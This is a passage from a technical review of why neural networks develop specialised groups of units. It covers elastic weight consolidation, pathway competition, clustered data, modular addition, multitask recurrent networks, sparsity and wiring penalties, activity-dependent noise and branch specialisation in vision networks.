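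A student that hadn't specialised had no idle unit, so it reused all its units for the second task, and forgetting decreased as the tasks became more similar. Even a student that had specialised on the first task didn't always show the hammer pattern, because large and unequal output weights at the start of the second task also pushed it towards reusing its old unit. Jarvis and colleagues found similar curves when networks learned to classify five handwritten digits and then another set of five that shared between zero and five digits with the first, though they describe this comparison as mainly qualitative.

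Specialisation also determined whether elastic weight consolidation worked. This method tries to prevent forgetting by adding a penalty to the loss during the second task:

(ξ/2) Σ F_i (W_i − W_i*)²

W_i* is the value of weight i after the first task, F_i estimates how important that weight is for the first task, and ξ sets the overall strength of the penalty. In a specialised student, the penalty keeps the active unit's weights close to their values after the first task and leaves the idle unit free to learn. With ξ at 0.01 or 0.0001, a specialised student performed very well on both tasks.

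In an unspecialised student, both units were equally important, so the penalty either kept both from changing or let both change. With ξ = 1 the student forgot little but couldn't learn the second task, and with ξ = 0.000001 it forgot the first task. These results come from a small model and tasks of intermediate similarity, but they show that the method assumes some weights are important and others are not.

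### Pathways that more examples use

So far, every pathway has been active on every example, but in a ReLU network, different inputs activate different units. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, model this with gated linear networks, in which gates that the researchers specify in advance switch each pathway on or off for each example. The whole network can compute nonlinear functions, while each active pathway remains linear and its training equations stay solvable.

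They checked this on the four-point problem from the discussion of Pinson's work, with one pathway active on each point. The predicted loss closely followed that of a ReLU network with small initial weights and 128 hidden units, which had formed four groups.

In this model, features that predict the output more strongly grow faster, as in ordinary linear networks. Weights on more of the active pathways also grow faster, because more examples contribute to their gradient. Saxe and colleagues call this second effect pathway counting.

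Training can favour sharing when tasks need the same feature, because a shared pathway receives a gradient on more examples. Suppose two equally frequent tasks need the same feature with strength 1. One balanced two-layer pathway is active on both tasks, and each task also has a private pathway. Each private pathway receives a gradient on only half of the examples, so it grows at half the percentage rate of the shared one. If all three start at strength 0.01, the shared pathway ends at 0.90 and each private one at 0.10. With ten tasks, the shared pathway ends at 0.98 and each private one at 0.02.

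Saxe and colleagues' main example has seven groups of inputs and seven groups of outputs. Each example pairs one input group with one output group, and the network must apply the same mapping whichever pair it is. Each input group has its own first-layer weights and each output group its own last-layer weights, but all 49 routes from an input group to an output group pass through the same hidden weights. The researchers trained only 28 of these routes, four for each input group. All 28 used the hidden weights, while only four used any one group's own weights, and the hidden weights changed √7 (about 2.6) times as much as each group's own weights.

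The network learned the same internal representation for an item whichever input group it arrived on. It also gave correct outputs on the 21 routes it had never trained on. Saxe and colleagues conclude that the race between pathways has an implicit bias towards shared representations.

However, the routing network started with a shared hidden layer and suitable gates. Its success shows that shared weights learn faster and generalise well when the tasks have the same structure, but not that an ordinary network would develop this arrangement. Competition between pathways also does not always leave one dominant. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) applies the same kind of reduction to ReLU networks on a task with several symmetric contexts, where all the pathways learn the feature with equal strength.

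The advantage of sharing also depends on the tasks agreeing. If the two tasks in the small calculation needed strengths of 1 and −1, their gradients for the shared pathway would almost cancel, and nearly all the learning would happen in the private pathways.

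## What in the data and tasks produces separate groups of neurons?

A shared pathway can lose its advantage when different features matter for different inputs. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) constructed data of this kind in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*. Ordinary networks with one hidden layer trained on it developed units for particular types of input, although the training data didn't label the types.

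### Inputs that fall into clusters

Abedsoltan and colleagues trained networks with 4,096 hidden units on 500,000 examples from 25 equally common clusters. Each input is a list of 60 numbers. The first 25 identify the cluster. In cluster 7, for example, the seventh number is close to 1 and the other 24 are close to 0. The next 25 are random, and only one of them matters in each cluster. In cluster 7 it is the 32nd number in the list, and the correct answer is a curved function of it (quadratic, cubic, sine or tanh). The last ten numbers never matter. Training used no cluster labels, and the networks had no separate component to route inputs to different units.

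To get the answer right, the network has to combine the number that identifies the cluster with the number that predicts the answer there. The specialisation score measures how much of a unit's weight vector w lies on one such pair:

S = largest value, over clusters c, of √(w_c² + w_{25+c}²) / |w|

Suppose a unit has weights of 0.6 and 0.7 on the two numbers for cluster 7, and the squares of its other weights add up to 0.15. Its weight vector has length 1, and its score is √0.85, or about 0.92. Abedsoltan and colleagues call a unit specialised if its score is at least 0.9, which means that at least 81% of its squared length comes from the weights on one cluster's pair of numbers.

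Many of the 4,096 units contribute almost nothing to the output. The percentages therefore refer only to active units, the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the total importance. A unit's importance is the length of its input weight vector times the size of its output weight.

| Activation function | Active units | Specialised share of active units | Specialised units (approximate) | Specialised units that respond mainly to their own cluster | Test error |
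|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 609 | 65.7% | 0.054 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 335 | 45.7% | 0.023 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 180 | 95.6% | 0.012 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 144 | 71.8% | 0.005 |

(ReGLU and SwiGLU units multiply two weighted sums, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. Both sets of weights have to line up with the same cluster, which makes the criterion stricter for them.)

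Chance doesn't explain these shares. When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomised the direction of each unit's weights within the 25 identifying numbers and within the 25 predictive ones, keeping the lengths the same, almost no unit reached a score of 0.9.

The ReLU network has the lowest share of specialised units but the largest number of them, because far more of its units are active. A higher share doesn't mean a better solution, since the SwiGLU network has a lower share than the GELU network but made much smaller errors.

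### Specialised weights don't guarantee selective activity

A unit can have nonzero weights for only one cluster and still respond to inputs from all of them. Suppose a ReLU unit has a weight of 3 on its cluster's identifying number, a weight of 1 on its predictive number and zeros elsewhere. Its specialisation score is 1. If we ignore the small noise in the identifying number, the unit's weighted sum is 3 + z in its own cluster and z in every other cluster, where z is the predictive number, which is random with mean 0 and variance 1. The unit is therefore active on half the inputs from each of the other 24 clusters, and only 45% of its total squared activity comes from inputs in its own cluster.

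Adding a bias of −2 turns these sums into 1 + z and z − 2. The unit now outputs zero on 98% of inputs from other clusters, and 93% of its squared activity comes from inputs in its own cluster. The score S is still 1 because it does not include the bias.

The trained networks contain both kinds of unit. Fewer than half of the specialised GELU units got most of their squared activity from their own cluster. In a second experiment, with 50 clusters whose identifying and predictive directions overlapped, 99.5% of the specialised ReLU units did. How selective the units become thus depends on both the arrangement of the data and the activation function.

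Abedsoltan and colleagues came closer to showing what the network uses. They recorded how much each active unit contributed to a ReLU network's output on each input, and grouped inputs with similar patterns of contributions. They then fitted a separate predictor within each group, using features taken from the network's weights. These predictors did better than a single predictor for all the data and approached the accuracy of predictors fitted using the true clusters. The pattern of active units therefore contains usable information about the cluster, although the researchers had to specify the number of clusters when grouping the inputs.

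### Why a unit settles on one cluster

Abedsoltan and colleagues study a simplified version of this problem and prove that units specialise. Their version has K clusters and 2K input numbers, every number has the same amount of noise, and all clusters use the same cubic curve. The noise is large enough for the clusters to overlap. The hidden weights start tiny and random, the output weights start at zero, and training follows the exact average gradient, as if the data were unlimited.

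Because the network's output is nearly zero at first, each unit evolves almost independently, as in early alignment. It turns in whichever direction increases the correlation between its activity and the correct answer. Let m be a unit's weight on a cluster's identifying number and v its weight on the predictive number, with the weight vector scaled to length 1. For a cubic curve, the cluster's contribution to the correlation is roughly proportional to mv³, ignoring its sign.

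Suppose the unit now divides its weights equally between two clusters. To keep the same total length, it has to divide m and v by √2 for each cluster, which reduces mv³ to a quarter. The two clusters together then contribute only half as much as one did, so the contribution is larger when the unit concentrates on one. A quadratic curve gives no such advantage, because its main contribution is proportional to v², which only halves for each cluster, so the two together contribute as much as one did. For the same reason, the student units in wide networks could learn the quadratic part of a teacher without matching individual teacher units.

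The theorem states that, for small enough initial weights, every unit comes as close as desired to the plane of a single cluster. Its initial direction determines which cluster it chooses. Each cluster is equally likely, and the units choose independently, so no mechanism has to distribute them. The probability that every cluster gets at least one unit is at least 1 − η if the number of units is at least

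K ln(K/η)

With 25 clusters, 196 units are enough for a probability of 99%. The proof covers only early training, before the loss has fallen much, and doesn't establish whether the units will respond selectively to their own clusters.

### Does specialisation save data?

For comparison, Abedsoltan and colleagues used the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), a method that predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples. It first finds which directions in the input affect the answer most and stretches the input space along them. With one or two clusters, the RFM did about as well as the neural networks. As the number of clusters increased, the RFM lost most of its advantage over a method that learns no features, and the networks outperformed both.

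The RFM must stretch every input in the same way. Averaged over all the clusters, every predictive direction is equally important, so it cannot favour any of them. It has to learn a function of all K directions, even though each example requires only one. A network with specialised units can use a different direction in each cluster.

A second theorem quantifies this advantage. If the identifying numbers contain no noise, on the order of K⁷ examples are enough for the network's error to approach zero as K grows. No fixed power of K is enough for the RFM, even if it is given the exact average importance of each direction.

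This result assumes that training finds the network with the lowest training error among all networks whose weights stay below a certain total size. Gradient descent might not find that network, so the result doesn't cover ordinary training. Abedsoltan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis of similar clustered data in which a network with a built-in router detected the clusters, while an ordinary network with comparable resources did not. The two results rest on different assumptions and don't contradict each other, but the claim that ordinary training saves data depends on the experiments, which all used artificial data, mostly with well-separated clusters.

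### Modular addition and its frequencies

Separate groups can also appear when the inputs don't fall into clusters. In modular addition, every pair of numbers is a possible input and the same rule applies to all of them. When He and colleagues trained 512 units to add numbers modulo 23, the arithmetic of the task caused the units to divide into 11 groups, each with its own frequency.

A unit in one of these groups has a weight for every possible value of the first number a and every possible value of the second number b. Both sets of weights form a wave, so the unit's weighted sum is

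cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ)

where φ is the phase and ω = 2πk/23 for frequency k, which runs from 1 to 11. The waves repeat after 23 steps, so they automatically treat 26 and 3 as the same number. To keep the calculation short, suppose that the unit squares this sum, as in He and colleagues' theory. The identity cos u + cos v = 2 cos((u − v)/2) cos((u + v)/2) then gives

activity = [1 + cos ω(a − b)] · [1 + cos(ω(a + b) + 2φ)]

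The network has added the two numbers, since a + b now appears inside a single cosine. But the result still depends on the phase φ. To remove this dependence, let the unit's output weight for each candidate answer c be cos(ωc + 2φ), and average the contributions of three units for which 2φ is 0°, 120° and 240°. All terms that contain the phase cancel, and the score for the candidate c is

½ [1 + cos ω(a − b)] · cos ω(a + b − c)

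The second cosine is largest when c equals a + b, up to a multiple of 23. Three units with a common frequency can therefore solve the whole task, but the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the next-best candidates. For a = 9 and b = 17 at frequency 1, the correct answer, 3, scores 0.212, while the neighbouring candidates 2 and 4 score 0.204.

Adding up all 11 frequencies with equal weight makes the answer much clearer. Every frequency favours c = 3, but the frequencies disagree about most of the other candidates, so their contributions largely cancel there:

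| Candidate answer | Score from frequency 1 alone | Score from all 11 frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 0.212 | 5.25 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.204 | −0.5 |
| 18 (twice a) | −0.122 | 2.375 |
| 11 (twice b, minus 23) | −0.122 | 2.375 |

All the remaining candidates also score −0.5 with 11 frequencies. The correct answer now has more than twice the score of its closest competitors.

Each unit's initial weights largely determine which frequency it takes, as He and colleagues found. If each of the 512 units independently took one of the 11 frequencies with equal probability, each frequency would get about 47 units on average, and the chance that any frequency got none would be negligible. As in the theorem on clusters, the network gets specialists for every frequency without any unit having to respond to what the others have missed.

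These groups specialise in features of one task, not in separate subsets of the possible sums. In the calculation above, removing one frequency would lower the correct answer's score for every pair of numbers, by between almost 0 and 1. An experimenter looking for groups that each handle separate sums would not find them, even though each unit has a clearly defined role.

### Twenty tasks in one recurrent network

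When a network learns several tasks, its units could specialise in whole tasks or in steps that tasks share. In 2019, a team of neuroscientists investigated this in recurrent networks, which can hold information in memory because their hidden units also receive each other's activity from the previous moment. Each network had 256 hidden units and learned 20 tasks modelled on laboratory experiments with animals. In the simplest task, the network had to respond in the direction of a stimulus. Others required it to respond in the opposite direction, remember a stimulus during a delay, or decide which of two stimuli was stronger. An extra input indicated which task to perform, and training mixed all the tasks at random.

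The team measured a unit's involvement in a task by its task variance, the variance of its activity across the task's stimuli. A unit with the same activity for every stimulus has a task variance of zero, however active it is, because its activity carries no information about the stimulus. The measure therefore excludes steady signals like those Yavuz found in a language model.

Sorting the units by their task variances in all 20 tasks revealed about 15 clusters. Most clusters served more than one task. One served the tasks that required a response in the opposite direction, and another served both simple decisions and decisions with a delay. The team lesioned the clusters one at a time by setting all the outgoing weights of their units to zero, and different lesions impaired different families of tasks.

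The clearest example involves two decision tasks with the same stimuli. Each stimulus had two properties, comparable to colour and motion. In context 1 the network had to decide on the basis of the first property and ignore the second, and in context 2 it had to do the opposite. For each unit, the team compared the task variances TV in the two contexts:

(TV_1 − TV_2) / (TV_1 + TV_2)

A unit with variances of 0.09 and 0.01 scores 0.8, which means it is mainly involved in context 1. Most units had scores near 1, near −1 or near 0, so they formed three groups:

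| Group | When its units are involved | Effect of the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Context 1 | The network fails in context 1, and the other decision tasks remain intact |
| 2 | Context 2 | The network fails in context 2 |
| Shared | Both contexts about equally | Performance falls in all the decision tasks |

This division comes from the network's weights. The input that signals each context inhibits the other context's group. Each group also excites itself and inhibits the other, so only the group for the current context remains active. Both groups send signals to the shared group, which is critical for the decision.

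The lesions of groups 1 and 2 form a double dissociation. Like Yavuz's zeroing, they could have removed a steady signal instead of information about the stimulus. The weights make this less likely, because group 1 received strong input from the first property and group 2 did not.

This division is consistent with the race between pathways. Two stimuli are compared in the same way in both contexts, so a shared group can learn from both. The relevant property differs between contexts, so a pathway that always passed on both properties would cause errors in each. But the team did not test this explanation by varying how much the tasks had in common.

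### Groups for steps, not for whole tasks

If the clusters perform steps that several tasks share, networks should be able to combine those steps in new ways. The team tested this by giving trained networks a combination of task signals. One task, responding in the opposite direction after a delay, requires the same memory step as an ordinary delayed response. The networks performed it well when the team replaced its signal with "opposite direction" plus "delayed response" minus "immediate response". Combining signals this way failed for tasks that required judging whether two stimuli matched, so only some tasks were built from reusable parts in this sense.

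Later work supports the idea of shared steps. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024) describes patterns of activity over time that each handle a subtask, such as memory or categorisation, and that recurrent networks often reuse in several tasks. One example is an attractor, a state that the activity returns to after a small disturbance, so it can store a memory. Pugavko, Maslennikov and Nekorkin (2023), in *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks*, extended the approach to networks whose units communicate by brief pulses, as biological neurons do. They trained these networks on 12 similar tasks and describe the solutions in terms of both specialised clusters and clusters with mixed selectivity.

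The tasks alone do not determine how many groups form. The 2019 team also trained 256 networks with different settings on the same 20 tasks. Among those that learned all the tasks, more than 80% of those with ReLU or a smooth version of it had more than five clusters, while about 80% of those with tanh or a rectified version of it had only two, the smallest number the sorting method could return. The team had no explanation for this difference. A network with few clusters may still be modular by Saha and colleagues' looser standards.

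Penalties on the weights and on the activity affected the number of clusters less than the activation function did. However, *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) found that such a penalty made task-specific subnetworks more distinct.

### Which properties of the tasks matter?

In both the clustered data and the context tasks, a feature matters in some situations and is irrelevant in others. If all 25 clusters had used the same predictive number and the same curve, distinguishing between them would not have helped the network. *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* also reports that single units specialise when the correct response depends on the context. It aims to reconcile brain experiments that found such specialisation with others that did not.

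Béna and Goodman found that specialisation also requires separable features, at least in their simple setup, where it appeared mainly when the network's resources were tightly limited.

Other experiments have given conflicting results on whether a shortage of units is necessary. Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, trained recurrent networks of several sizes on different numbers of tasks from the same set of 20. They calculated the modularity score Q from the absolute values of the weights between hidden units. Q rose with the number of tasks in networks with 25 or 16 units, but had no clear relationship with it in networks with 64 or 32.

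Wu and Gu interpret this as an adaptation to limited resources that may let the network reuse its units efficiently. But the networks with 25 and 16 units also performed worse on average and struggled to learn many tasks. The increase in Q shows that overloaded networks are wired differently. Showing that the modular wiring helps them would require comparing equally small networks with high and low Q.

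Units don't always need to be in short supply to become specialised. The networks in the 2019 experiments had 256 units, and the results were similar with 128 and 512. Abedsoltan and colleagues' networks had about 160 hidden units for every cluster in the data. These findings are compatible with those of Wu and Gu if a shortage of units affects how strongly they connect to each other, while the differences between tasks affect what they respond to.

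### Learning tasks together or one after another

Researchers disagree more sharply about the effect of task order. *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* (2026) compares recurrent networks that learned a single task, several tasks at once, or several tasks added one by one. Networks that learned several tasks became more modular than those that learned one, especially when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity. Networks that learned the tasks one by one became the most modular, and they also lost less performance when selected connections were removed.

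The 2019 team found the opposite tendency when it trained networks on a sequence of tasks, using a method similar to elastic weight consolidation to prevent forgetting. In the two context tasks, the three distinct groups largely disappeared. Most units were involved in both contexts to a similar degree, and only small groups remained specific to one context. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex of a monkey that had learned similar tasks showed a comparable mixture.

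The method used to prevent forgetting may be one reason for the difference. It keeps important weights nearly fixed, so a network may have to solve a new task with units that already have another role. The 2019 team got a similar mixture when it prevented some weights from changing. This suggests that restricting the weights causes the mixing, and that learning tasks in sequence wouldn't necessarily have the same effect without that restriction.

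Adding connections during training may also produce separate groups of neurons. In one of Wu and Gu's experiments, networks of 84 units started with no connections between units and gained ten after every 500 batches of training, up to 800. They ended up more modular than networks that had all 800 connections from the start, whether the new connections were random or favoured units that were close together. New connections also give a growing network extra capacity to learn, which a network with protected weights lacks.

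The experiments also measure different things. Q describes the wiring, while the 2019 team's scores describe what individual units respond to. Béna and Goodman found that modular wiring need not produce functional modularity, so a network's connections could become more modular while its units' responses become more mixed. Measuring both in the same networks, with and without protected weights, would show whether the results really conflict.

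## Do sparsity, wiring costs and noise make networks more modular?

Neurons can form groups when a network learns tasks with different requirements, even if training rewards only correct answers. Extra pressures, such as a cost for every connection or noise in the units' activity, might make these groups more distinct or produce groups that wouldn't otherwise form. This idea comes from simulated evolution, in which networks change through random mutation and selection instead of gradient descent. Shi and colleagues' paper on multitask networks traces it to two classic results.

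Kashtan and Alon reported in 2005 that modular networks can evolve under "modularly varying goals", which change over time but share the same subgoals. For example, a network might have to detect whether two images both contain a shape, and later whether at least one of them does. If it has a separate detector for each image, only the last step has to change when the goal changes. Clune, Mouret and Lipson reported in 2013 that selection for lower connection costs can also promote modularity. A connection between units that work on unrelated subgoals adds to the total cost but contributes little, so selection tends to remove it.

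Gradient descent has no mutations that delete a connection outright. Researchers who want a similar pressure usually add a penalty to the loss.

### Making long connections expensive

Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, placed the 400 hidden units of a recurrent network on a square grid and trained it on the same 20 tasks that the team of neuroscientists had used in 2019. They added this penalty to the loss:

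λ (Σ |w| + A Σ d |w|)

The first sum covers all the weights and biases. The second covers only the connections between hidden units, and d is the distance between the two units each connection joins. If A is 1 and the grid has sides of length 1, a connection of strength 1 between units 0.8 apart adds 1.8λ to the loss. The same connection between neighbours 0.05 apart adds 1.05λ.

Because of permutation symmetry, a unit's position in an ordinary layer doesn't affect the network's output. With the distance term, swapping two units still leaves the output unchanged but can lower the penalty. Gradient descent has difficulty making such swaps, since moving a unit's role across the grid would weaken working connections before new ones could replace them. Liu and colleagues therefore also let the training procedure swap units directly. Béna and Goodman note that two studies of wiring costs needed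 an additional technique before modules appeared, so a wiring cost alone may not be enough.

About 100 of the 400 units remained important after training. Liu and colleagues grouped these into functional clusters by their task variances, and units in the same cluster were close together on the grid. To test whether this could be due to chance, they shuffled the positions of the important units 10,000 times. In the trained network, far fewer units lacked a neighbour from their own cluster than in the shuffled versions, and the clusters covered less space. Networks trained with A = 0, or with no penalty at all, were indistinguishable from their shuffled versions.

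This comparison tests where the clusters are but not how distinct their functions are. The 2019 networks formed functional clusters without any wiring cost, so the distance term seems mainly to place units from the same kinds of clusters closer together. It caused no obvious loss of performance. On the square grid, networks with the distance term had lower error for a given sparsity than networks with the plain penalty. When the units were arranged in a line, the two performed about equally well, including on a harder set of 84 tasks.

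### Why L1 and L2 penalties differ

The plain penalty on |w| is the L1 penalty, or Lasso. The L2 penalty, which has the same effect as weight decay under ordinary gradient descent, is proportional to w². Suppose a weight would settle at a positive value s without any penalty, and moving it elsewhere adds ½(w − s)² to the loss. With an L1 penalty of λ|w|, the best value becomes s − λ, or zero if s is smaller than λ. With an L2 penalty of ½λw², it becomes s/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.1 this gives:

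| Value without a penalty | Value with L1 | Value with L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.045 |

Both penalties reduce the strong weight by about a tenth, but only L1 removes the weak one. If that weak weight let one task's computation slightly influence another's, L1 would remove the influence and L2 would leave most of it. L2 also favours spreading a contribution over several weights, because two weights of 0.5 have half the L2 penalty of a single weight of 1. Their L1 penalty is the same.

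Shi and colleagues compared these penalties in a network with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units. Its input is two numbers, a and b, each written as seven binary digits. The network must apply five rules to them at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each rule has its own seven outputs, for the last seven binary digits of the result, but every rule can use all the hidden units.

To find out which rules a weight serves, Shi and colleagues set it to zero and measured the average squared change in each rule's outputs. For each rule and each layer, they counted only the quarter of the weights with the largest effects and treated the other effects as zero. Let p_r be rule r's share of a weight's total effect, after an adjustment for the size of each rule's outputs. The concentration of the weight's effect is

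z = (Σ p_r² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

A weight that affects all five rules equally has z = 0, one that affects two rules equally has z = 0.375, and one that affects a single rule has z = 1. A layer's modularity score M is the average z of its weights, with weights that have larger effects counting more.

Removing the network's 194,700 weights one at a time is slow, so to follow M during training, Shi and colleagues estimated each weight's effect from the slope of the outputs with respect to that weight. After 5,000 epochs, the median M for the deepest block of hidden weights was 0.277 without a penalty, 0.481 at L1 strength 1, 0.883 at strength 5 and 0.874 at strength 10. Strength 5 in their labelling corresponds to a coefficient of 1 in the loss. When they removed the weights of the finished networks one by one, M in the second and third blocks again rose up to strength 5 and then levelled off.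 The L2 penalty at strength 5 produced lower values in these blocks than L1 did.

The first block of weights showed no such steady increase. Shi and colleagues suggest that early features are useful for several rules, while later layers make the rules' requirements easier to tell apart. They support this with a result from linear regression, where L1 can reliably pick out the relevant variables only if they are not too strongly correlated with irrelevant ones. The argument applies to a linear approximation of the network and doesn't prove that training will find separate groups.

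### Do the extracted parts work on their own?

Shi and colleagues then kept only the weights selected for one rule and set all the others to zero. The remaining subnetwork preserved much of the accuracy on that rule and did worse on the other rules. They found the same pattern with logical rules, with pairs of handwritten digits and in a small transformer.

Part of this selectivity follows from the method. A weight in the last layer feeds only one rule's outputs, so it has no effect on the other four rules. The subnetwork for addition therefore loses every output weight for multiplication, so its multiplication outputs become constant whatever the hidden layers compute. The rise in M is better evidence of specialisation inside the network, because Shi and colleagues calculated it separately for the hidden layers.

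Shi and colleagues also reused the subnetworks in new combinations. The rule a(a + b) can be computed by adding a and b and multiplying the result by a, or by adding a² and ab. They connected the subnetworks to follow each route, without retraining. At strengths 5 and 10, both combinations matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on the rule. So the subnetworks can work outside their original setting, although the experimenters chose the routes and converted each intermediate result into clean binary digits.

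Recombination also worked in networks trained without a sparsity penalty, so the penalty was not necessary for reusable subnetworks to form. It did make them much smaller.

The accuracy figures for the subnetworks are relative to the full network they came from, so they don't measure how much the penalty itself lowers accuracy. In a shorter benchmark with a penalty throughout, networks trained on all five rules got 76% of the binary digits right on average, compared with 87% for networks trained on one rule each, so sharing one network between the rules lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points under those settings. Giving a rule priority doesn't reliably improve its performance either. Multiplying the loss for addition by five lowered accuracy on addition as well as on the other rules.

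### Noise that grows with activity

Noise can favour separate groups of units even when training does not directly penalise connections. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units to compute four independent functions, each with one input and one output. A modular network would carry each input through its own group of units. But a network can instead mix the inputs in its early layers and unmix them later, and there are vastly more solutions of this kind.

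During training, Qian and colleagues added random noise to the activity h of each hidden unit, with variance σ²|h|^α. With α = 0, every unit receives equally strong noise. With α = 1, the variance is proportional to the activity, as in Poisson noise, which resembles the variability of some biological neurons. With α = 2, the standard deviation is proportional to the activity. Four clear groups of connections formed with α = 1 and α = 2, but not with α = 0.

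In a network with one hidden layer, the noise adds an average squared error of

σ² Σ W_ki² |h_i|^α

where W_ki is the weight from hidden unit i to output k. To see how this can favour separation, take a linear network that has to pass on two inputs unchanged. A separate solution uses h_1 = x_1 and h_2 = x_2. A mixed solution uses h_1 = (x_1 + x_2)/√2 and h_2 = (x_1 − x_2)/√2, and recovers the inputs with output weights of ±1/√2. For the input (1, 0), the added errors, in multiples of σ², are:

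| Noise | Separate solution | Mixed solution |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| α = 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| α = 2 | 1 | 1 |

With α = 0, the added error doesn't depend on activity. It is just an L2 penalty on the output weights, which is the same for both solutions. With α = 1, the added error is larger for the mixed solution, because two moderately active units add more noise than one fully active unit. Consistent with this, Qian and colleagues found separate groups in a linear network with Poisson noise when only one input was nonzero at a time.

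With α = 2, nonlinear networks formed groups but linear ones did not. The exact calculation is intractable for nonlinear networks, but Qian and colleagues' approximate analysis suggests that the effect should be weaker for activation functions that flatten out. Networks with tanh or sigmoid units were indeed less modular than those with ReLU-type units. Dropout also made connections modular. Switching a unit off at random changes its output by its whole activity, so the variance grows with the square of the activity, as it does for α = 2.

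They could replace the noise with a fixed penalty on the products W_ki²|h_i|^α, summed over the layers. This penalises a unit's activity in proportion to the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Penalising activity alone also produced groups, but left some units permanently inactive.

In Qian and colleagues' linear test, an L1 penalty made the wiring sparse but didn't produce modular groups. The apparent conflict with Shi and colleagues' results may come from what each study measured. Qian and colleagues looked for groups of units with similar incoming connections, whereas Shi and colleagues' M measures how far each weight's effect is concentrated on one rule. Units can have few connections without forming separate groups, and a weight can mainly affect one rule without belonging to an isolated group. The two studies also used different networks and tasks.

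The groups that formed under the activity-dependent penalty followed the structure of the task. When Qian and colleagues changed the task so that two of the four inputs had to be mixed before the functions were applied, the first layer had three groups and the later layers had four. When the task instead required mixing two of the results at the end, the network kept four groups until the last layer. The penalty did not specify how many groups to form or where to mix them.

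### How much data and noise does this take?

To discover that an output ignores an input, a network needs examples that show what happens when that input changes slightly. With more inputs, nearby examples become rare. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples needed for modular connections grows roughly as

D · m^D

where D is the number of independent inputs and m is the number of examples needed for one. For m = 5, this gives 50 examples for two inputs, 2,500 for four and 93,750 for six. Their experiments also showed exponential growth. If the network had the correct separation built in from the start, it could in principle learn all the functions with about m examples, because each example provides information about every function.

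In Qian and colleagues' small networks, stronger noise made the connections more modular but also raised the error, even when they switched the noise off for testing. The value they used in their main experiments, σ = 0.1, roughly balances these effects. The fixed penalty avoids random disturbances during training, but researchers still have to choose its strength.

Once enough data had made the connections modular, networks trained with the fixed penalty withstood noise better than networks trained with L2. The evidence for better generalisation comes from a different experiment, in which the researchers built the separation into the architecture. They trained networks on two opposite quarters of a circle and tested them on the other two. Networks that processed the two coordinates separately before combining them usually generalised, and fully connected networks did much worse. In about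 two or three of every 20 runs, though, the separated network learned a different function that fitted the training data but failed on the new quarters.

### Is built-in structure enough?

Building separate modules into a network doesn't ensure that they take different roles. Béna and Goodman gave each of two modules a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module can recognise its own digit and then needs only one bit from the other module, indicating whether the other digit is odd or even.

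Even under these favourable conditions, specialisation stayed weak when the modules had a tenth of the possible connections between them, although the structural score Q was high. Each module had 25 units, so a tenth is about 62 connections in each direction, far more than a one-bit message requires. Specialisation rose sharply only when very few connections were left.

Béna and Goodman found the same trend with three measures. They trained a separate classifier to read each digit from a module's activity, tested how much removing one module impaired such readings, and compared a module's activity while one digit stayed the same and the other changed.

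The resource that had to be scarce for modules to specialise depended on their inputs. The number of connections between modules mattered most when each module received only one digit, while module size mattered most when both modules received both digits. In the second case, the modules specialised once a single module was too small to recognise both digits. Increasing how often the two digits were the same prevented specialisation, because recognising one then largely revealed the other.

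Specialisation also changed while the network processed a single example. If the modules had many connections between them, their specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate. When only one digit was visible, both modules began to specialise in it. A module's specialisation score can therefore depend on when researchers measure it.

Béna and Goodman's measures can also miss some divisions of labour. When each module had its own output, one module often made all the decisions while the other supplied context. The two modules were doing different jobs, but the measures rate this arrangement as less specialised because the deciding module needs information about both digits.

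### Branches in vision networks

AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, is evidence that built-in separation can lead groups of neurons to specialise. Its first two layers were split into two branches so that it could train on two graphics processors, and the branches could not exchange information until after the second layer. One branch developed mostly black-and-white detectors for edges and stripes, and the other developed colour detectors.

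Voss and colleagues (2021) report in *Branch Specialization* that this split reappears when AlexNet is retrained, in other architectures with two early branches, and on another set of photographs. They propose a feedback loop to explain it. If the early part of a branch happens to contain slightly more colour features, the later part can build more useful colour features from them, which makes further colour features in the early part more useful. They describe the loop as hypothetical, and the recurring split doesn't by itself show that the loop causes it.

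They also examined InceptionV1, another image classifier, whose layers have branches of different sizes. In one layer, all 30 curve-related features were in a branch with 96 of the layer's 480 units. If each feature were equally likely to appear in any unit, the chance of this would be below 1 in 10²⁰. But that branch applied larger filters, which cover more of the image and might suit curves better. Filter size can't be the whole explanation, because the corresponding branch in the preceding layer had the same filter size but specialised in colour contrasts.

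Branches may give a fixed location to groups that would form anyway. Voss and colleagues analysed the weights between the first two layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. The largest difference in connections to the next layer was between colour and black-and-white units. In the later branched layers of AlexNet, however, any specialisation was too subtle for them to be confident it was real.

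These findings are consistent with Béna and Goodman's if specialisation requires both a useful division in the data and a barrier between modules strong enough to preserve it. AlexNet's early branches had no connections between them, while many of Béna and Goodman's modules could exchange a lot of information.

### Competition and the risk of circular evidence

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided the hidden layers of image classifiers into 4, 8 or 16 competing modules. In each of these layers, only the module with the strongest activity for a given image passed on its output and learned from the classification error. Mixture-of-experts models usually rely instead on a separate learned router to choose which modules to use.

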